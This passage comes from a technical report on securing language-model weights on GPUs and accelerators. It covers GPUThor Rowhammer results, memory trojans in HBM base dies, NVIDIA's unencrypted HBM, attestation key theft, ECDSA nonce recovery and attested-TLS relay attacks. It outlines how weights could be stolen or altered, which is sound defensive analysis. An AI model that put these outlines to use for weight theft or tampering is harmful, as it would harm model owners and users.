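A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, showed that this defence was not enough. They found a way to access the chosen rows much more intensively and tested it on four NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory:

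| Attack | Card | Flipped bits per GB, without ECC |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

With so many flips, some occur close enough together to exceed what ECC can correct. The researchers turned on ECC on the A6000, attacked four memory banks, and caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one it did not detect. In that case, three bits had flipped in the same block. ECC processed this as a single error and changed a fourth bit while trying to correct it, so the GPU continued running with corrupted data.

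Detection did not always prevent harm. After a detected error, programs on the GPU could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped them. The researchers gained administrator control of the host computer by corrupting page tables with either detected or undetected errors, although the attack that used detected errors worked only if the host's hardware did not restrict the GPU's access to host memory. Accelerators that compute on data before checking a layer tag have a similar delay.

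The detected errors also made the GPU less available. They occurred about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card and required a reset. Assuming a typical cloud repair time of 18 minutes, the researchers estimated that an attacker could keep the machine offline for about 5.5 hours a day. An accelerator that authenticates its memory would face the same problem if it shut down after every failed check.

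The GPUThor tests produced no bit flips on newer cards with GDDR6 or on a card with HBM2, and the GPUHammer tests produced none on an A100 with HBM2e. The researchers suggest that these memories may have different defences against Rowhammer or may tolerate more accesses before bits flip. A more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

ECC offers even less protection against a trojan. It uses a fixed formula without a secret key, because its purpose is to correct accidental errors. A trojan in the memory can change the data and then change the check bits to match. These codes are usually linear, so a pattern of bit flips that goes undetected on one set of data and check bits goes undetected on any other valid set. The trojan would not need to read the original values, so encrypting them would not help. An authentication tag prevents this because its formula depends on a key that never leaves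 the compute die.

A trojan in a single memory chip of an A6000 could reach only about a twelfth of the weights, because the card spreads its data over 12 chips. An attacker would have to find enough vulnerable bits in that part of the model, put trojans in several chips, or place one in the path that all the data share. TBT needed only 24 weights, but they could come from anywhere in the last layer, so its results do not show how well an attack limited to one chip would work.

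### Security arguments and missing tests

No one appears to have published a test of a secure accelerator against a working memory trojan, and designers support their security claims with reasoning. Hua and colleagues argue that MGX's encryption is as secure as standard counter mode if no address uses the same version number twice. They also argue that its tags detect altered, moved and old data, and are as secure as the keyed hash that produces them.

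This is strong evidence about the design, because a successful trojan would have to break well-studied cryptography or violate one of the assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about the finished hardware, where a mistake in the circuit might repeat a version number, skip a check under heavy load or let the arithmetic units use data before the check finishes. Reasoning can also overlook an attack, as the repeated-read weakness in Seculator and Securator shows.

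GuardNN's hardware prototype would not detect a trojan altering weights, because it encrypts memory in counter mode without authentication tags. A trojan between the accelerator and its memory could flip chosen bits in the weights, and the accelerator would keep computing. The complete design includes tags that should detect such changes, but Hua and colleagues evaluated them only in simulation.

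In the research on trojans, Zhao and colleagues assumed an accelerator with unprotected memory, and the TBT study measured the effects of flipping bits without any cryptographic check. Researchers could test a trojan against memory protection by using a reprogrammable chip to place it between a fully protected accelerator and its DRAM. The trojan would flip listed weight bits, ignore writes, restore old blocks and return blocks from the wrong address. The test would need to determine whether the accelerator stops before any affected result leaves the chip, including when it reads the same weights several times or the trojan interferes only once in many hours.

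## Why datacenter GPUs leave on-package memory unencrypted

The NVIDIA H100 keeps model weights in plaintext in its on-package memory (HBM), so a trojan in that memory would not have to defeat any cryptographic check. Academic designs such as GuardNN distrust all memory outside the compute die, whereas NVIDIA trusts the whole package, which contains both the compute die and the HBM. The GPU encrypts data that enter or leave the package and relies on access control to protect the data inside it.

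NVIDIA calls this feature confidential computing, the general term for using TEEs to run workloads on machines that someone else controls. A typical user is a company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider and wants to prevent the provider's staff from copying its model.

### How weights reach the arithmetic units

NVIDIA's GPUs already had a protected memory region for playing films, which only a secure display circuit could read. The company adapted the idea for the A100 in a trial on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that the host and neighbouring GPUs could not reach the A100's protected region, and that only encrypted and authenticated traffic could enter or leave it. This design kept data confidential but did not guarantee the integrity of data or code. NVIDIA added full confidential computing with the H100 in 2023.

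On an H100, a model's weights typically take this route:

1. The model file stays encrypted in storage until the machine passes attestation. A key service then releases the decryption key into protected memory, as NVIDIA describes for workloads that run in containers.
2. Software in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU decrypts the file. The CPU, which must support AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, encrypts that machine's memory with its own key.
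3. The GPU cannot read this private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the weights again and puts them in a bounce buffer, a shared area of ordinary memory that an attacker on the host can also read.
4. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it and writes the plaintext to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the HBM.
5. The arithmetic units read the weights from that region for every token, with no further decryption.

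The GPU decrypts each weight once, when the model loads. If the HBM were encrypted, the GPU would have to decrypt each weight again for every token it generated.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the transfer of weights from the CPU to the GPU uses AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with authentication tags. The CPU and GPU each count the messages sent, and the receiver checks each message against its own count, so a replayed message fails. This gives the transfer confidentiality, integrity and freshness, but none of these cryptographic guarantees applies once the weights are in HBM.

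Much of the software and firmware behind this process is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and recording the traffic between the CPU and an H100. They found that each of eight copy engines has its own set of four keys, covering both directions of transfer for ordinary programs and for the operating system.

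Gu and colleagues also found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue pointers readable and changeable, so a malicious host might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The time some transfers take also reveals their size. Neither gap exposed any weights, but the weights travel through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA driver, and the researchers could only infer how it handles them.

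### What changed from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA followed Hopper, the H100's generation, with Blackwell and then Rubin. The main changes to confidential computing in these later generations have been in the links between chips.

| Generation | Link between CPU and GPU | Links between GPUs | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Unencrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted, with hardware support for a direct link | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Almost certainly plaintext |
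| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | Encrypted | Encrypted, 72 GPUs | No clear statement |

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Hopper's multi-GPU mode assigns eight GPUs and four NVLink switches to one virtual machine. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, so anyone who could tap those links could read or alter the traffic.

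Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, but software support came later. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA still limited a confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA now lists this configuration for the B200 and B300.

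Support for the direct link is also arriving slowly. Two industry standards, TDISP and IDE, let a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU as a trusted device and encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, so the data no longer need a bounce buffer. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must support this. Gu and colleagues found that Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers with driver version 590. Linux gained initial support for the direct link in February 2026.

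With Rubin, NVIDIA extends the protected domain to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview and VentureBeat report that the rack encrypts every bus.

NVIDIA also offers a Confidential Bare Metal mode for AI companies that run their models on a dedicated machine in someone else's building. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the AI company's host software and administrators are trusted, but the infrastructure owner is not. That owner physically possesses the GPUs, so protecting the memory inside them matters more than it would against a remote attacker.

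### Whether NVIDIA encrypts HBM

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their on-package HBM. NVIDIA says this is because memory inside the package is secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers.

Two papers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM, and neither is strong enough evidence by itself to settle the question. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) write in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the B100 introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. They give no source and did not test the claim, because no cloud provider then offered a B100 with confidential computing. Jain and colleagues, who developed CloakLM to scatter weights across GPU memory, state that HBM holds plaintext under both Hopper and Blackwell confidential computing. They did not test this either, and they describe NVLink as encrypted without noting that Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves it unencrypted.

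NVIDIA's own documents support Jain and colleagues. The August 2025 release notes describe the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition in almost identical paragraphs. Both GPUs use bounce buffers, allow one GPU per virtual machine, and lack support for automatic replacement of encryption keys. Only the RTX PRO 6000 paragraph includes the sentence "Transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted."

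The location of the memory explains the extra sentence. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 in separate chips soldered to the circuit board around the GPU, while the B200 uses HBM inside the package. If NVIDIA also encrypted the B200's memory, it would have had good reason to say so in the matching paragraph.

Nertney and Mandakolathur updated their white paper for Blackwell in the same month. They describe the new encryption of NVLink and the direct PCIe link but do not mention HBM encryption. One of their stated goals is to stop interposers on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory", which are outside the package.

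NVIDIA's later post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists launching work securely and moving encrypted data from the CPU as the two sources of slowdown on Blackwell GPUs. It doesn't mention memory encryption, but it also covers the RTX PRO 6000, which encrypts its memory, so the omission doesn't show whether the B200 does too.

The B200's HBM is therefore almost certainly unencrypted, although NVIDIA has not said so as directly as it did for the H100. Whether Rubin encrypts its HBM is less clear. NVIDIA's product page describes the GPU's memory as protected, which could mean access control, encryption or both. The page also describes confidential computing in general as encrypting data during execution, but this doesn't settle the question, because the page applies the same description to Hopper, whose HBM is unencrypted. Rubin reportedly encrypts "every bus", which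 could in principle include the connection to HBM, but the reports name only the CPUs, the GPUs and NVLink. Without a clearer statement, a model's owner should assume that Rubin's HBM also holds plaintext.

### What the RTX PRO 6000's encryption leaves unclear

In its sentence about the RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA promises confidentiality but does not name the encryption mode or mention authentication tags or version numbers, so there is no basis for assuming integrity or freshness.

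Nertney and Mandakolathur list replay attacks among the threats that confidential computing covers, but they attribute this protection to message counts that the CPU and GPU keep for transfers between them. Protecting the GPU's reads from its own memory would need a separate mechanism.

The missing details matter more on this card than on a B200 because an attacker has a better chance of reaching chips on a circuit board. An interposer could alter the encrypted weights if there are no tags, and could also restore old data if there are no freshness checks. DDRop exploited the lack of freshness checks in server CPUs.

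The card shows that encrypting a GPU's entire memory is practical at some speeds. Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. Bandwidth is an obstacle, since Wccftech lists 22 TB/s for each Rubin GPU. The AES unit in Gueron's CPU design processes about 51 GB/s, so a Rubin GPU would need about 430 such units, while an RTX PRO 6000, with about 1.6 TB/s, would need about 31. The extra units would make encrypted HBM more expensive but not impossible.

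### Probing inside the package

NVIDIA's decision to leave on-package memory unencrypted depends on three assumptions: that attackers cannot probe the inside of the package, that access control stops software from reading protected memory, and that every part in the package is trustworthy.

The premise that on-package memory is hard to probe has the best support. HBM connects to the compute die through a thin piece of silicon beneath both, and each HBM4 stack has 2,048 microscopic data lines. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to open the package and get through several dense layers, with a high chance of destroying the chip.

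The GPU would also have to keep running throughout the attack, because DRAM soon loses its contents without power. An attacker cannot move an HBM stack to another computer like a socketed memory module in a cold-boot attack. Resetting the GPU would not expose the data either, because the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes the protected memory before making it visible to the host.

This argument depends on cost, and an attacker with enough money might sacrifice many GPUs to get one copy of a valuable model. Probing DDR5 has become cheap, so the cost of probing HBM may fall too. But the DDR5 attack relied on a socket and relatively large contacts, neither of which exists inside a GPU package. NVIDIA covers "basic physical attacks" but explicitly excludes "sophisticated" ones, which clearly include probing HBM.

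### Keeping software out

One firewall stops the CPU from reading protected GPU memory over PCIe, and another blocks other GPUs. Once a GPU compute engine has accessed the protected region, it can no longer access memory outside that region. The copy engines can access both, but they encrypt protected data on the way out. NVIDIA also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal information about a running model.

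Gu and colleagues tested part of this by reading the entire 16 MB address range through which the host controls an H100, in about 4.2 million reads spaced four bytes apart. Turning on confidential computing reduced the share of reads that returned a value other than zero or an error code from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why the registers need to remain visible.

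The test measured exposure and found no way into protected memory. This result is good evidence that the firewall works as described, but it cannot rule out a flaw in the secret firmware behind it.

Encrypting HBM would not remove the need for access control, because the encryption engine decrypts data for any request that the GPU accepts. An attacker who gets the GPU to read protected memory would still receive plaintext. Encryption with authentication tags helps against attacks that bypass the GPU's request system, such as Rowhammer. Olgun and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip bits in HBM2 (*An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, 2023), although GPUThor caused no flips on a card with HBM2 and GPUHammer caused none on an A100 with HBM2e. None of these tests covered the HBM3E in a B200 or Rubin's HBM4.

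### Who makes the memory stacks

The assumption that every part is trustworthy is weakest against a supply-chain attacker, because NVIDIA does not make the memory. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all HBM. Each stack has several DRAM dies on top of a base die, and every read and write passes through the base die.

That makes the base die a better place for a trojan than a single DRAM die. On a GPU with eight HBM stacks, a trojan in one base die could reach about an eighth of the weights. But if the attacker added the trojan to the base die's design, every stack of that type would contain it, and a GPU that used only those stacks would expose the entire model.

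HBM4 gives such an attacker more opportunities. Manufacturers traditionally made base dies with the same process as their DRAM, which is poorly suited to complex logic. For HBM4, SK hynix has TSMC make its base dies, and Samsung uses its own foundry division's logic process. These processes fit many more transistors into the same area. Suppliers are also developing custom base dies with circuits chosen by the customer. More complex logic involves more engineers, design tools and purchased circuit blocks, and makes a small addition harder to notice.

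The 800-square-micrometre trojan that Zhao and colleagues designed would occupy 0.0008 percent of a 100-square-millimetre base die. An HBM trojan might need a different circuit, but it would not have to find an input image in the memory traffic.

The number of parts also makes inspection harder. Wccftech lists 12 NVIDIA and HBM4 chips in each Rubin GPU and 1,296 in a full rack, probably counting each HBM stack as one chip. Attestation doesn't help, because its report contains hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings, which would not reveal an extra circuit in a memory stack.

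A deliberate attack by an HBM supplier seems unlikely. Each supplier has a great deal to lose, and a trojan in a mass-produced part would be present in many thousands of stacks that customers could examine. There is also no widely known case of a trojan in a commercial HBM stack. These reasons apply less to a single employee, or to a company that sells circuit designs to the supplier, because few buyers have the equipment to find the small change that either might make.

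GPU makers may also have little freedom to reject an HBM supplier they distrust. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027.

### What a trojan could do with plaintext HBM

A trojan in plaintext HBM could find and alter a model's weights, and ECC would not stop it. It could also help an attacker who controls the host to steal the model. Part of an H100's memory is outside the protected region, and the host can read and write it freely. The compute die enforces the boundary between the protected and unprotected regions, but both can be in the same HBM stack. A trojan in the stack's base die could copy weights from the protected region to the unprotected one without sending any request to the compute die. The attacker could then read them over PCIe.

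The open area would also make the trojan easier to control. The host could write a secret pattern there to activate the trojan, then list the weights to alter. This would be far faster than signalling through prompt lengths and the volume of memory traffic.

No one appears to have demonstrated this attack, and it would be difficult to build. The trojan would need to find free moments between the GPU's own memory requests, and its designer would have to know how the GPU distributes addresses across stacks. But NVIDIA's access control, as publicly described, would not prevent the attack, because all of that control is on the compute die.

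Memory encryption would stop the theft, because the trojan would copy only ciphertext, but the host could still activate the trojan. Protecting against altered weights would also require authentication tags and, if the trojan could restore old data, a freshness check.

The memory also holds targets other than the weights. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU keeps command queues in protected memory and loads the main firmware for its control processor into device memory. The GPU checks the firmware's signature as it loads, and Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware prevents anyone from modifying it afterwards. That protection should block writes from software, but a trojan inside the memory would not need to send a write request. Unless the GPU checks the firmware again as it runs, the trojan might be able to change the code that manages the GPU, which could be more useful to an attacker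 than changing a few weights.

### How the academic designs compare

The academic accelerators provide the protection that NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs lack, but mostly on paper.

| Property | GuardNN and MGX | TNPU | H100 and B200 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory confidentiality | Counter mode | AES-XTS | Access control only | Encryption, mode not stated |
| Memory integrity | Tags (optional in GuardNN) | Tags | Unkeyed ECC only | Not stated |
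| Memory freshness | Version numbers computed on the chip | Version table in protected memory | None | Not stated |
| Address secrecy | None | None | None, but the wires are inside the package | None stated |
| Evidence | Simulation, plus a GuardNN prototype without tags | Simulation | Commercial products | Commercial product |

The B200 entry assumes its HBM is unencrypted. Address secrecy is the only property that none of these designs provides through cryptography or randomization. Keeping the memory inside the package hides the addresses from a bus probe, but a trojan in the base die would receive all of them.

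NVIDIA could not simply copy MGX for all data, because GPUs have caches. Weights are the easiest data to protect, because a single version number could cover them during inference, and the GPU would need only tags and an encryption engine.

SILK offers another possible compromise by authenticating a language model's data without encrypting them. If the model's weights are already public, authentication would prevent the more serious attack, in which a trojan changes how the model behaves. A company with secret weights would still need encryption to stop a trojan from copying them.

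### AMD and Google accelerators

AMD's best-documented technology in this area is SEV-TIO, a CPU feature that lets a confidential virtual machine exchange data with an approved device, including an accelerator. It uses the same standards as NVIDIA's direct link. It protects the connection, so it does not determine whether an AMD accelerator encrypts its own HBM.

In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a comparison of AI chips that refers to events in late 2025, elsiejang1 wrote that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This is a secondary source, and Google may have added support since. That support would not necessarily include memory encryption, since the H100 supports confidential computing but keeps weights in plaintext HBM.

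An accelerator without its own TEE can still be part of a protected system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes native support in the accelerator from a bridge that connects it to a protected CPU environment. With a bridge, the CPU can control who sends work to the accelerator, but it must send the accelerator usable weights. If the accelerator cannot encrypt its memory, it stores those weights in plaintext.

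These differences matter to companies that run the same model on several kinds of chip, because an attacker who wants the model's weights needs to break only the least protected system that holds them. Anthropic, for example, uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to elsiejang1.

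## Trust in the compute die, its keys and attestation

An accelerator can protect a model in untrusted memory with encryption, authentication tags and freshness checks. But the compute die creates the keys, runs the checks and computes on the plaintext, so an attacker who controls the die or has its keys can defeat all three protections.

GuardNN is a good model case because it distrusts everything outside the accelerator, including the host CPU. Hua and colleagues still have to make several assumptions:

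- **Design and manufacture:** A trusted company designs and makes the accelerator, so the encryption engine, the firmware and every other part work as intended.
- **Device key:** The company puts a different private key in each chip and keeps no copy that could leak.
- **Certificate:** The company certifies only keys that belong to genuine chips.
- **Random numbers:** The chip's random number generator produces values that nobody can predict.
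- **Isolation:** Attackers cannot observe or change anything inside the chip.

The design does not cover attacks that measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Other researchers have used such attacks to recover a network's structure and weights.

### From the factory to the first weights

The manufacturer gives each chip a private key for signing messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. NVIDIA burns the H100's private key into fuses on the die, and Gu and colleagues found that only one of the GPU's security processors can access it. If factory equipment generates such keys, an employee who runs that equipment could copy them. With a copied key, ordinary software could pass as the chip, accept a model's weights from their owner and save them in plaintext. If the chip instead generates its own key and exports only the public half, the employee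 has no private key to copy. A hidden circuit could still make the chip choose its key from a short list that the attacker knows.

Next, the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. An insider who controlled this step could certify any number of false devices without touching a chip. NVIDIA uses a chain of five certificates, from the company's root certificate down to the key that signs a GPU's reports. The customer's software checks the chain against its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. The software also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, but this helps only after someone has discovered a theft.

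Nobody can replace a fused key, so it has to stay secure for the life of the chip. The personal blog mohakchugh.is-a.dev describes NVIDIA's as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, without naming the algorithms. If a fused key relied on one of the affected algorithms, an attacker might be able to calculate the private key from the public one, and the only complete remedy might be new hardware.

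The user then checks the device. GuardNN returns its public key and certificate in response to the GetPK instruction. An H100 also sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The customer's software compares these hashes with approved values from NVIDIA. An insider who could sign both altered firmware and an altered list of approved values could make a malicious version pass. A chip with a hidden circuit could pass without either change, because the check does not look for extra circuits.

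The user and the chip now agree on a session key. Each chooses a secret random number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each can then compute the same key from its own secret number and the value it received, but an eavesdropper cannot. The chip signs its value to prove that it came from the certified device. If a hidden circuit makes the chip's random numbers predictable, an attacker who recorded the traffic can compute the session key and decrypt the weights.

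Predictable numbers can also reveal the chip's permanent key. GuardNN's prototype signs with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method that needs a new secret number *k* for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message, then

s = (h + r × private key) / k

where all the arithmetic is modulo a large public prime. Anyone who receives the message knows *r*, *s* and *h*. An attacker who also learns *k* for a single signature can therefore calculate

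private key = (s × k − h) / r

Hardware random number generators have failed in practice. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where an instruction that ordinary software uses could return poorly random values while signalling success. Software that relied on the instruction could have created predictable keys, but the flaw does not show that AMD's internal attestation keys were weak.

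The user encrypts the weights with the session key and sends them through the untrusted host. GuardNN decrypts them on the die and re-encrypts them for off-chip memory with a memory key it created for the session. The weights are briefly in plaintext, so a hidden circuit could copy them, but it would have to get perhaps 140 GB out of the chip unnoticed.

Stealing the memory key would be much easier. The key in GuardNN's prototype has only 128 bits, so a circuit that leaked one bit per second, for example by slightly delaying a memory access, would leak the whole key in about two minutes. Anyone with the key and a copy of the encrypted memory could recover all the weights, since the addresses and version numbers are not secret. The circuit could instead make the engine use a fixed key the attacker already knows. The ciphertext would look normal in both cases. If the circuit also leaked the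 key for the authentication tags, a memory trojan could alter weights and compute valid tags for them.

When the computation ends, GuardNN signs its record of the run, which takes the prototype 4.8 milliseconds. The record shows which instructions the chip received, but not whether it multiplied correctly. A trojan in the arithmetic units could therefore change the output before the chip hashes it, and the signature would still be valid. To detect the change, the user would have to check some of the results on another machine.

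### What an attestation report can show

The H100 derives the key that signs its attestation reports from the secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore produces a different signing key, which the fused device key then certifies. A valid report is good evidence that the signer has a certified key and that the GPU started with the listed firmware.

Attestation cannot show that the silicon matches its design. A chip can hash its firmware because firmware is data that the chip can read, but it cannot read its own wiring. Suppose a factory makes one GPU exactly as designed and another with a small extra circuit. Both receive genuine keys and certificates, load the same firmware and produce equally valid reports. A self-test would help only if the attacker had not anticipated it, because the result would come from the same suspect die. Checking the silicon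 requires comparing the physical chip with the design, for instance by removing its layers and photographing them. That destroys the chip, so it can be done only on samples.

Many accelerators lack even the limited assurance of a signed report. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no attestation on 34 of the 44 accelerators that researchers had used in TEE designs. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had complete attestation systems, and only on particular products. Without attestation, a user cannot distinguish a real accelerator from software that imitates it.

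### A stolen CPU key and a borrowed GPU report

In the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues used a memory probe to steal an Intel signing key, showing that a device's signing keys do not always stay secret. The CPU read lookup-table entries that depended on the secret number *k*, so observing a single signing operation was enough to recover the private key.

The stolen key belonged to a small Intel program that certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. The researchers used it to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any report they liked. The CPU had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status, so the attack did not depend on a missing security update.

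Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to steal a key from the GPU. This broke a separate assumption, that the GPU report comes from the machine the customer is using. Software in a genuine CPU TEE should ensure this, but the forged CPU report let the researchers run that software without protection. The method worked on both applications they tested, including a front end for a language model.

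This particular attack would not work on GuardNN as designed. Its signing firmware fits in 256 KB of local memory, so a probe on the DRAM bus could not observe the signature calculation. GuardNN also doesn't depend on a CPU's attestation.

Server CPUs will remain vulnerable for some time. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption engine, and AMD plans no mitigation.

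Some services have therefore started to check where a machine is, or to accept only individual CPUs known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation operating a machine vouch that the machine belongs to it. These measures make it harder for a stranger to pass off a computer at home as a protected server. But they require customers to trust the datacenter operator with physical security, and many had hoped confidential computing would make that trust unnecessary.

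### A guessed test key on a relative of the A100

NVIDIA sold the CMP 170HX card for cryptocurrency mining in 2021. It has the same GA100 chip as the A100, according to the technology site KOCPC, but NVIDIA's firmware limited its speed and memory. Petri Krohn's conference talk *FACEB13D exploit* (MRMCD, September 2026) described how to remove those limits.

NVIDIA distributes an encrypted production version and an encrypted test version of each piece of firmware. It used the simplest form of AES, so the padding at the end of the files appeared as a repeating pattern. The key for the test version was also easy to guess. Both versions contained the same code, so once Krohn could read the test version, he could effectively read the production version. The production code had a flaw that let the host computer change settings it was not supposed to change. Exploiting this flaw raised the card's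 usable memory from 8 or 10 GB to 64 GB.

The guessed key opened the test firmware but could not sign new firmware. The talk describes no theft of a signing key or device identity. KOCPC reports that Jon Pry of Arizona State University, in a June 2026 paper, also defeated a protection in the card's security processor without using the signing keys.

These attacks broke the assumption that trusted firmware works as intended. The signature check worked correctly, since the flawed code did come from NVIDIA. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, such a flaw is serious on Ampere, the A100's generation, because the hardware checks only the most privileged code, which then checks the main firmware. On a GPU with attestation, the flawed code would also produce an approved hash until the manufacturer withdrew it.

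The mining card was not a confidential-computing product, and its flaw may not exist on newer GPUs. Hopper and Blackwell use a different security processor and boot in fewer stages, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's CPUs used an insecure hash in the signature check for microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP.

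### Attested connections to the wrong machine

A secure device doesn't protect weights that their owner sends to a different device. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with TLS, a protocol in which a certificate normally identifies the server. Attested TLS uses this protocol to carry evidence from a TEE. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that attested TLS protocols did not verify the server's identity. The client could verify that it had reached a TEE running the right software, but not whose machine it was.

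This allows a diversion attack. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has stolen the attestation key of one machine anywhere in the world. The attacker redirects a connection to that machine and uses the key to produce acceptable evidence. This breaks the assumption that valid evidence must come from the intended machine. Sardar counts TEE.fail among the practical uses of this attack. The abstract of *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* identifies two vulnerable protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard.

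In a relay attack, the attestation evidence comes from an honest machine but the client's data go to the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues modelled seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, when the two sides set up their keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found that none of the seven prevented a relay attack.

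The attack requires a temporary key to leak from the honest machine. The attacker can then present that machine's genuine attestation evidence in a different connection. The evidence may cover the server's public key and random values from the client, but it doesn't cover a secret that only the two ends of the connection share, so it doesn't prove which machine can decrypt the data sent afterwards.

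Three makers of software that uses attested connections, Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, published security advisories in 2026. The first public vulnerability received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless's product and a Meta system vulnerable. The Meta system is apparently Private Processing for WhatsApp, which SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists as affected.

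Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could obtain the temporary key. *TEE Anchor* considers attested TLS robust if the evidence covers the server's certificate, and assumes that defeating it would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues argue that the protocols fail even without physical access. They cite the AMD random number flaw as one way a temporary key might become predictable, but do not show that this happened in any affected product.

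They propose finishing the connection setup first, then requesting fresh evidence that covers a secret derived from it. Sardar knows of no attack on this method, but the formal proof is unfinished. Privasys adopted the method in September 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a similar method, TLSLatch, which links the evidence to the current connection and checks the service's identity separately. TLSLatch works with existing applications and certificates.

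GuardNN is less exposed to relay attacks because the accelerator signs the key exchange itself and keeps its temporary keys on the die. The host can pass messages between the user and the chip but cannot compute the session key. If the user accepts any certified accelerator, the host could still divert the exchange by substituting the certificate of a chip whose key an attacker has stolen. If the user accepts only the public keys of particular chips, the attacker would need the key of one of those chips.

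### How much code has to be correct

A system's trusted computing base is every part that must work correctly for its security claims to hold. A fixed-function accelerator can have a much smaller trusted base than a GPU, because the accelerator has few instructions and can leave its complex software on an untrusted host.

| System | Trusted part | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| GuardNN prototype | Original accelerator | 9,000 |
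| GuardNN prototype | Added protection | 8,300 |
| GuardNN prototype | Firmware for the new instructions | 4,500 |
| Intel CPU with H100 | NVIDIA's kernel driver | 1.4 million |
| Intel CPU with H100 | TDX module, which manages protected virtual machines | 35,000 |

The two listed parts of the CPU-GPU system contain about 66 times as much code as the whole GuardNN prototype. The true difference is larger, because the GuardNN count includes the accelerator's hardware design, while the CPU-GPU count omits both chips, their firmware, the guest operating system and NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. But the GuardNN prototype is small and has no authentication tags. Hua and colleagues estimate that a full-size version would have tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

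Wang and colleagues counted 9,612 lines in NVIDIA's driver that support confidential computing. Most of the driver is unrelated to security, but the customer has to trust all of it because it runs inside the protected virtual machine, where a flaw could expose the weights before they reach the GPU.

A customer who uses a CPU-GPU pair must also trust Intel or AMD as well as NVIDIA, and TEE.fail shows that a failure on the CPU side can make the GPU's attestation worthless. Intel describes a joint service with NVIDIA that verifies both devices, so customers do not have to use two separate services, but this would not by itself detect a CPU report signed with a stolen key. Wang and colleagues also warn that a CPU maker's service may gain access to sensitive details of the accelerator, such as its identity and security settings.

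Line counts are a better guide to the risk of accidental mistakes than to the risk of sabotage. A smaller design is easier to review, but a malicious designer needs to add only one small circuit, and a factory could add it after the review.

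## The cost of memory protection for large language models

Memory protection can slow a language model in three ways. The encryption engines may process data more slowly than the memory supplies it. Version numbers, authentication tags and hash trees use memory bandwidth that would otherwise carry weights. The arithmetic units may also have to wait while an engine decrypts a block or checks its tag.

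### Time per token

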